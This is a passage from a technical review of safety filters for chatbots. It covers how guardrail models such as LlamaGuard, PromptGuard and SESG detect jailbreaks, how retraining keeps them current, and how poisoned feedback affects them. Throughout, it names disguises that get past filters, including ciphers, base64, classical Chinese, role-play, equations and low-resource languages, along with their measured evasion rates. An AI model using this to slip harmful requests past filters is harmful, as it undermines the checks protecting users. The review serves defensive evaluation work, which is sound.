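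Some filters were much more consistent than others. The last column of this table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across eight techniques, with GPT-4o as the chatbot and the filter reading only the prompt. A few of the published figures for both checks combined contradict the prompt-only figures, so the table leaves them out.

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts on the same topics flagged | Jailbreak prompts caught |
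|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% | 10–76% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 38–95% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 24–100% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0–97% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 94–100% |

PromptGuard flagged every prompt in the plain test, harmless or not, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks means little. If PromptGuard is excluded, the finding that at least one filter detects nearly every technique depends heavily on o3. o3 would cost $0.0096 per test sample, or $9,600 per million, and it wrongly flagged one in seven harmless prompts. GradSafe, which looks for a typical pattern in how training on the prompt would change a model's parameters, did almost as well as o3 on plain requests but missed every prompt made with one jailbreak technique.

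Both studies' findings can be true of the filters they tested, because the prompts were different. Xin and colleagues took their harmful requests from public benchmarks, and most of the jailbreak techniques either left the harmful aim easy to recognise or made the prompt look strange. Young's new prompts are polite, and many would seem ordinary at work. Xin and colleagues' main tests also used jailbreaks that were not adapted to the filters. In a smaller experiment, attackers who adjusted their prompts in response to a filter's decisions succeeded much more often, though still less often than with no filter.

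Filters flagged requests for a history of bomb technology and for a poem about the Holocaust, both clearly harmless. But the harmless half of the test also includes a request for instructions on remotely accessing a cash machine, which many operators would want a filter to flag. The actual false positive rates may therefore be slightly lower than those in the table.

### Encoded prompts

A detector's average score across many jailbreak styles can hide complete failure on one of them. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, including harmful requests disguised in ten ways. Encoding the request, for example with a Caesar cipher or base64, caused the largest drops in performance and is the only disguise for which the paper gives exact scores.

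| Guardrail model | F1 on all prompts | F1 on encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 0.912 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.884 | 0.435 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.883 | 0.484 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.864 | 0.000 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.605 | 0.473 |

PolyGuard-8B had the best average score but was nearly the worst on encoded prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B had a mediocre average but was the best of all 18 models on encoded prompts, so an operator who expects encoded text would choose it over PolyGuard-8B.

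The labels for the encoded prompts look unreliable. The small and large versions of ShieldGemma have identical scores on these prompts in both languages, as they would if both flagged every prompt. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of prompts labelled unsafe, so an F1 of 0.473 would mean that only 31% were labelled unsafe. But the attack prompts came from a collection of harmful requests, so nearly all of them should be labelled unsafe.

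Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they probably failed to decode many of the prompts. If so, the test penalises guardrails for correctly flagging encoded harmful requests. Only four of the 18 models scored higher than ShieldGemma, so most would have done better by flagging every encoded prompt. WildGuard's score of zero is less ambiguous, because it caught none of the encoded prompts labelled unsafe.

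The overall scores may be too high for the reason Fomin gives. The harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so a guardrail could do well partly by telling the two collections' styles apart.

### One model for every kind of threat

A detector that must recognise fraud, hate speech and misbehaving software agents may detect each less well than a specialised detector would. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built the GuardZoo benchmark to test this. It contains 32,460 prompts and conversations from nine data sets, relabelled with one list of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled each item, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models did not all agree.

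The researchers also built RouteGuard, in which one model reads each conversation and sends it to any of five specialists, or to none if it looks safe. They trained RouteGuard and several single models on seven of the data sets. They tested all of these systems on unused examples from those seven and on two data sets left entirely out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test set.

| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources |
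|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B, retrained | 0.905 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, retrained | 0.913 | 0.369 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 0.915 | 0.663 |

The three systems score within about a point of each other on familiar sources, but Qwen3Guard is 29 points behind the other two on held-out sources. A developer who tested only on familiar sources would have missed this gap and might have chosen Qwen3Guard over LlamaGuard.

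The decline from about 0.91 to 0.66 overstates how much the other two systems got worse, because a smaller share of the held-out examples are unsafe. The published scores imply that at least 58% of the familiar test examples are unsafe, compared with at most about a quarter of the held-out ones. A detector whose recall stayed at 92% and whose false positive rate stayed at 12% would have an F1 of 0.92 if 60% of the examples were unsafe, but only 0.77 if 20% were.

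Whether an operator needs specialists depends on the task. One retrained LlamaGuard model did almost exactly as well as RouteGuard at deciding whether something is unsafe, but RouteGuard was better at identifying the type of harm in the held-out data, with a category F1 of 0.53 against 0.46 when every example counts equally.

The specialists' advantage was largest for threats unlike the others. In agent safety, which covers cases such as a program deleting someone's emails without permission, the smallest specialist had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the best single model. On social risks, however, the largest single model beat the largest specialist. RouteGuard as a whole scored less than a point higher than the best single model at naming harms from familiar sources, perhaps because it sometimes sends a conversation to the wrong specialist.

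A reasonable plan would be to start with one model and add a specialist only for a threat the model handles badly. Mo and colleagues didn't test new languages or kinds of threat that were missing from all the training data, so their results can't show whether specialists help with those.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

Most prompts to a public chatbot are harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are toxic. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% catches 950 of the 1,000 toxic prompts. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 20,930 flags, or 4.5%, are correct. At 30 seconds per flag, a person would need 174 hours to check them all.

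| False positive rate | Toxic prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

Raising recall from 95% to 100% at a false positive rate of 2% would add only 50 correct flags and raise the share of correct flags to just 4.8%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, but the table assumes that recall stays at 95%. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more toxic prompts. MULI, for example, lost nearly half its recall on ToxicChat when the false positive rate went from 1% to 0.1%.

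Evaluations should always report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything at one threshold can still be useful at another. In the test by Xin and colleagues, PromptGuard flagged everything and looked useless. When Piet and colleagues compared detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, a recall of about 87%. Some of the difference comes from the harmless prompts, which were everyday chats in one test and hard negatives in the other.

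The operator should set the threshold on a sample of ordinary harmless traffic, then keep it fixed while measuring recall on each held-out category, style and language. The operator should also remeasure the false positive rate in each group, because a threshold that suits one collection can flag far more harmless prompts in another, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 10 of the 10,327 harmless prompts held out in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, which is enough for a rough estimate. A detector that flagged none of the 417 harmless prompts of Xin and colleagues could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.7%.

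Some filters return only a verdict, so the operator can't choose their threshold. They can still be compared fairly with filters that return a score. If a verdict-only filter flags 14% of the harmless prompts, the operator can set the scoring filter's threshold so that it also flags 14%, and then see which catches more toxic prompts.

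## Updating the detector when new styles and topics appear

Held-out tests identify toxic prompts that a detector misses today, but users keep finding new ways to disguise such prompts, and new laws and company policies add prohibited topics. Each time, someone has to collect examples, turn them into training data and retrain the detector. For a new disguise, this has to happen before many people copy it.

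Updating a detector can take very few examples of a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful jailbreak from each of six types and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at other harmful requests. Retraining a guardrail model on the imitations cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%.

In an August 2026 paper, Ming and colleagues describe SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a system that works in a similar way on live traffic. Since April 2026, it has been the main way that Sangfor, a Chinese IT security company, updates a commercial guardrail. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Sangfor, and the first author did the work as an intern there. The team has released its test sets, but outsiders can't check how the system performs on customers' traffic.

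### One round of SESG

A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail is failing on some kind of prompt. They write a description of the failure and attach at least 30 examples. The description serves much the same purpose as a concept prompt, but is longer and also lists what doesn't count. The gambling description covers coaching people to bet or cheat, and excludes academic analysis and warnings about gambling.

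If the prompts have a new form, a language model derives rewriting rules from the examples. One new form was classical Chinese, the old literary language, for which the model derived four rules:

- Put the request into the classical style.
- Replace explicit terms with allusions.
- Sometimes present the request as fiction or scholarship.
- Vary surface features such as honorifics.

SESG applies combinations of these rules to plain prompts from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones, and each rewritten prompt keeps its original label. The harmful prompts cover ten categories, so the guardrail gets examples of the new form on many topics. The system discards any rewritten harmful request that could pass for a real discussion of history.

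A new topic needs different data from a new style, because the wording is ordinary and there are no rewriting rules to learn. The language models imitate the examples and vary details, such as replacing poker with baccarat. All the harmless prompts are hard negatives on the same topic, such as a question about how banks detect illegal flows of money.

Three language models write the prompts, partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests. They produce about 4,000 prompts per round, half of them harmful, usually split evenly between Chinese and English. Another step checks each prompt's format and label against criteria that a model writes from the staff's description. For a new form, it also checks that the prompts cover the ten categories. Faulty prompts go back for repair.

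#### Weighting the batch toward errors

The current guardrail then classifies every prompt eight times. A prompt counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard prompt and adds some easy ones: at most a quarter as many as the hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles worse, and at most half as many for the other label.

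Role-play prompts are a good example. The original guardrail flagged 97% of the harmful ones but also 67% of the harmless ones, so it handled the harmless label worse. The published totals for this round imply roughly these counts:

| Label | Hard prompts, all kept | Easy prompts kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,104 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Harmful | 570 | 285 | 855 |
| Both | 1,674 | 561 | 2,235 |

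The harmless prompts are still the majority, but by less than they would be if SESG kept the hard prompts alone.

#### Retraining and release

In each round, SESG trains a new guardrail from the base model on the data kept from all rounds so far. This takes longer than adjusting the current version, but it helps the guardrail retain what it learned earlier, and Sangfor can discard a bad round without it affecting the next version.

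Sangfor can release the new version if its F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data. In all other cases, it uses reinforcement learning to try to correct the remaining errors, with a larger penalty for missed harmful prompts than for false alarms. After two failures, staff take over.

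An update round takes about 16 hours: 2 of staff time, 5 for generation, 3 for checking and 6 for training. Reinforcement learning adds about 8 hours, and two of the six rounds in the paper needed it. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the threat, which could easily be longer than the round.

Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The guardrail's F1 on false claims about which country a place belongs to rose from 21.6 to 99.0. The published scores appear to be the same ones used to decide each release, so every released version had to score at least 95 on its own threat. This may make the scores slightly too high, though there were at most two attempts at each threat.

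### Why the easy prompts matter

Ming and colleagues tested training only on the prompts that the guardrail gets wrong, using gambling and role-play as test cases. They report that dropping the easy prompts lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points.

| Prompts kept | Number, gambling | F1, gambling | Number, role-play | F1, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
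| Hard, with more easy prompts for the weaker label | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
| Hard, with more easy prompts for the stronger label (SESG) | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

The role-play F1 score for hard prompts only is probably a mistake. The paper gives 89.37 for both F1 and recall, but that recall and the reported false positive rate of 3.11% imply an F1 of 93.6 on this test set, which would make the loss on role-play about 5 points instead of 9. The gambling figures are consistent. With hard prompts only, the guardrail missed 36 of 357 harmful prompts and flagged 35 of 399 harmless ones, compared with 4 and 6 under SESG's method.

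Having fewer training prompts can't explain the whole drop in performance from training on the hard prompts alone. For gambling, giving the extra easy prompts to the wrong label produced a larger training set than SESG's but a worse guardrail. Most of the hard prompts in that round were harmful, so a guardrail trained mainly on them could learn to flag too much.

Piet and colleagues found something similar with a jailbreak detector that they retrained every week on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when they retrained it on all the data and 97.8% when they used only the most uncertain half. Without retraining, it caught 98.0%, so retraining on only the uncertain half did not help.

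Training on the data SESG selects works about as well as training on the full batch, so SESG's main benefit is smaller training sets. Each round trains on the data from all earlier rounds, so the reduction grows over time.

### Finding topics that nobody has reported

Sangfor learns of most new topics from customers. SESG also searches live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data. It computes an embedding for each conversation and finds the 10 training samples closest to it. The novelty score is the average cosine distance to those samples:

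novelty(x) = (1/10) × sum of (1 − cos(x, x′)) over the 10 nearest training samples x′

SESG sets the cut-off by scoring each training sample against the rest of the training data and taking the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of samples exceed. It recalculates the cut-off after every update, so a topic that the guardrail has learned no longer looks new.

Suppose the cut-off for the novelty score is 0.30. A question about passwords has a similarity of 0.90 to each of its 10 nearest samples, so its novelty score is 0.10 and SESG ignores it. A question about baccarat has five neighbours at 0.70 and five at 0.60. Its novelty score is (5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.35, so SESG keeps it for the next step.

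SESG then groups the conversations it has kept into clusters and sends each cluster to staff once it reaches 30 conversations. If 45 conversations are about betting and 12 are about a new video game, staff see only the betting cluster. This step is necessary because the cut-off alone keeps too many conversations. Even if live traffic matched the training data exactly, about 1% of it, or 10,000 conversations in every million, would exceed the cut-off.

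A high score means only that a conversation is unusual, so staff still have to decide whether a cluster is harmful. The score can also miss a new kind of harm on a familiar subject. One of the territorial prompts asks about the chilli paste in Chongqing hot pot as if Chongqing were in South Korea, and its embedding may well be close to those of ordinary questions about food. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 threats the score found, so we can't tell how much it adds to customers' reports.

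#### AdaptiveGuard

An earlier system relies on an anomaly detector to decide when to update. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, trained a small classifier with 137 million parameters and measured how far each new prompt's internal vector was from the average safe and the average unsafe training prompt. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the training prompts vary in each direction:

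d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the prompt's vector, μ is the average for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the training vectors. Suppose the training vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A shift of 5 from the average gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

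AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two distances and treats the prompt as new if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training data. It then updates the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

In tests with ten jailbreak types, the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks and wrongly marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as new. The classifier usually needed two updates to reach its best detection rate on a jailbreak type, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

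These results are less impressive than they look because all ten types were new forms, such as ciphers and long role-play templates. The training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, so length alone could have made many of the jailbreaks look unusual. The updates also used only jailbreaks, but in live use, harmless prompts in an unusual form would trigger updates too. The experiments don't show whether AdaptiveGuard would learn to block those prompts.

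Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its anomaly detector never reacted to the territorial claims or to dangerous safety advice, such as switching on an extractor fan during a gas leak, so AdaptiveGuard made no updates for these topics. Its F1 was 18.8 on the territorial claims and 70.1 on the safety advice. The detector did react to some of the gambling prompts, which also use ordinary wording, so an anomaly detector doesn't miss every new topic. For gambling and the three new forms, the researchers gave AdaptiveGuard SESG's whole batch of training prompts, and it still scored lower than SESG.

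### Does one style prepare a detector for the next?

Sangfor's guardrail went through six rounds of updates, each for a different threat. If learning to detect one threat helped it detect others, its scores on later threats should have risen before the rounds for those threats began.

| Threat, in order of training | Original version | Just before its own round | Just after | Flagging everything |
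|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 69.8 |
| 2. False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 69.4 |
| 3. Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| 4. Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 64.2 |
| 5. Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 79.7 |
| 6. Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 62.4 |

The scores are F1. The last column, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, shows the score a detector would get by flagging every prompt. Just before their own rounds, the guardrail scored below that level on all three new topics and only 3 to 8 points above it on the three new forms. The test sets over-represent prompts that an earlier version had misjudged, so the guardrail was probably somewhat better on typical prompts of each kind.

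The last threat is the most informative because five rounds came before it. The user disguises a harmful request as equations and asks the chatbot to solve them. The guardrail's F1 on this disguise stayed between 57 and 69 through the five earlier rounds, two of which trained it on other disguises, and reached 97 in the round that trained it on this one. Learning to recognise harmful requests in classical Chinese or role-play evidently did little to help the guardrail recognise them in equations.

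The gains carried over to other attacks of the same style. Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail on three published attacks that they hadn't used for training, one for each new form. These test sets contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms, but recall can be calculated from the F1 scores. The share of prompts caught rose from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 80% to 96% for role-play and from 63% to 86% for mathematical disguise, each in the round for that form. These results are good evidence that the guardrail learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's own traffic.

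Peng and colleagues also tested variants of the styles they had trained on. For example, they trained the guardrail on jailbreaks in Caesar cipher and ASCII codes, then tested it on Morse code. The variants' success rate fell by 93.6% on average across all six types, so training on one style can cover a fairly broad range of variants. Pattern filters that a language model wrote from the same examples lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants than the guardrail did.

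A detector can perform very poorly on a completely different style of prompt. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly retrained detector on two automated attacks that search for text to add to a harmful request. The jailbreaks in its training data had all been written by people. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% from one attack and 14% from the other.

A second method did better, at 51% and 79%, because it doesn't depend on how the prompt looks. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the method replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with ten other known harmful requests, one at a time. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak. The method is too slow to run on every prompt, but it can supply the examples for the next update.

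#### Better transfer with larger models

Other papers report more transfer. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that consults written notes about past attacks. Each note describes when to block a request and when to allow a similar harmless one, so the guardrail can be updated by adding or editing notes, without retraining. With notes from one attack, it averaged 80.8 on the other attacks, compared with 92.8 on the attack the notes came from. These scores are the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts blocked and the share of harmless ones allowed, which differs from the F1 used elsewhere.

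Choi and colleagues describe this as retaining 87% of the performance, but the guardrail already scored about 61 without any notes. Notes from a different attack raised that score by roughly 20 points, compared with 32 for notes from the same attack.

Even then, examples of the new attack helped. When the notes covered five attacks but not a sixth, which uses persuasive wording, the guardrail let through 46.6% of the harmful prompts. After it updated its notes using live examples, it let through 27.0%, but it also refused 5.4% of harmless prompts, up from 2.5%.

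The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which adjusts selected parts of the chatbot instead of adding a separate detector. When trained only on plain harmful prompts, the adjusted chatbot rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training data also included two kinds of jailbreak. The likely reason is that a chatbot must already be able to interpret a disguised request to answer it, so the defence only needs to link that ability to a refusal. A small guardrail such as Sangfor's, with 1.7 billion parameters, may first have to learn to interpret each disguise.

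A better model won't help much with new topics, because the operator decides what to prohibit. Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three other base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Before any updates, these models scored 88 to 90 on classical Chinese, above the production guardrail's 73, but only 17 to 20 on the territorial claims. SESG's ten categories follow the local rules where Sangfor's guardrail runs and include damage to the country's reputation. An operator elsewhere would need a different list and might not want to block some of these prompts.

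### Where updating fails

The one threat that SESG couldn't resolve was an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text for training models. The language models that write SESG's training prompts are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor, and the guardrail failed twice before staff took over. AdaptiveGuard also needed more updates for prompts in Zulu than for most other types, but it eventually caught all 50 in its test. A developer could try translating the existing seeds with a dedicated translation model before giving the problem to staff.

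SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, because these make up nearly all of Sangfor's traffic. It doesn't cover requests spread over several messages, so services whose users have long conversations would need to generate and label whole conversations.

#### Poisoned examples

Any system that learns from its users can also learn from attackers. Someone could send hundreds of harmless prompts on one subject to try to make the detector block that subject, or try to get harmful prompts into the training data with harmless labels.

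Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on their guardrail's notes. When an attacker could write false notes directly, at a rate of 20%, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 32.1%. Notes meant to let harmful prompts through raised the share that got through from 2.1% to at most 2.5%. The main danger in this test was therefore that real users would lose access to a subject. Giving unchecked notes a tenth of the normal weight brought refusals of harmless prompts back to 10.8%. The researchers didn't test an attacker who also knew the guardrail's instructions.

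Systems differ in how much they rely on people to keep detectors up to date. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its collections of jailbreaks automatically, for example every week or month, from newly published sources and its own feedback. Piet and colleagues' detector labelled its own training data after the first month. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, doing as well as a detector retrained on human labels. But the jailbreaks in that data changed slowly, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

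Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation to defend against poisoning. It takes about 2 hours per round, a small burden compared with blocking a legitimate subject for every customer. But staff confirm only the description and the examples, while language models write and check the 4,000 prompts. If the description is too broad, the automated checks will apply the same mistake to the whole batch. It would be sensible for staff to also read a sample of the harmless prompts, and to test each new version on ordinary traffic about the same subject before releasing it.
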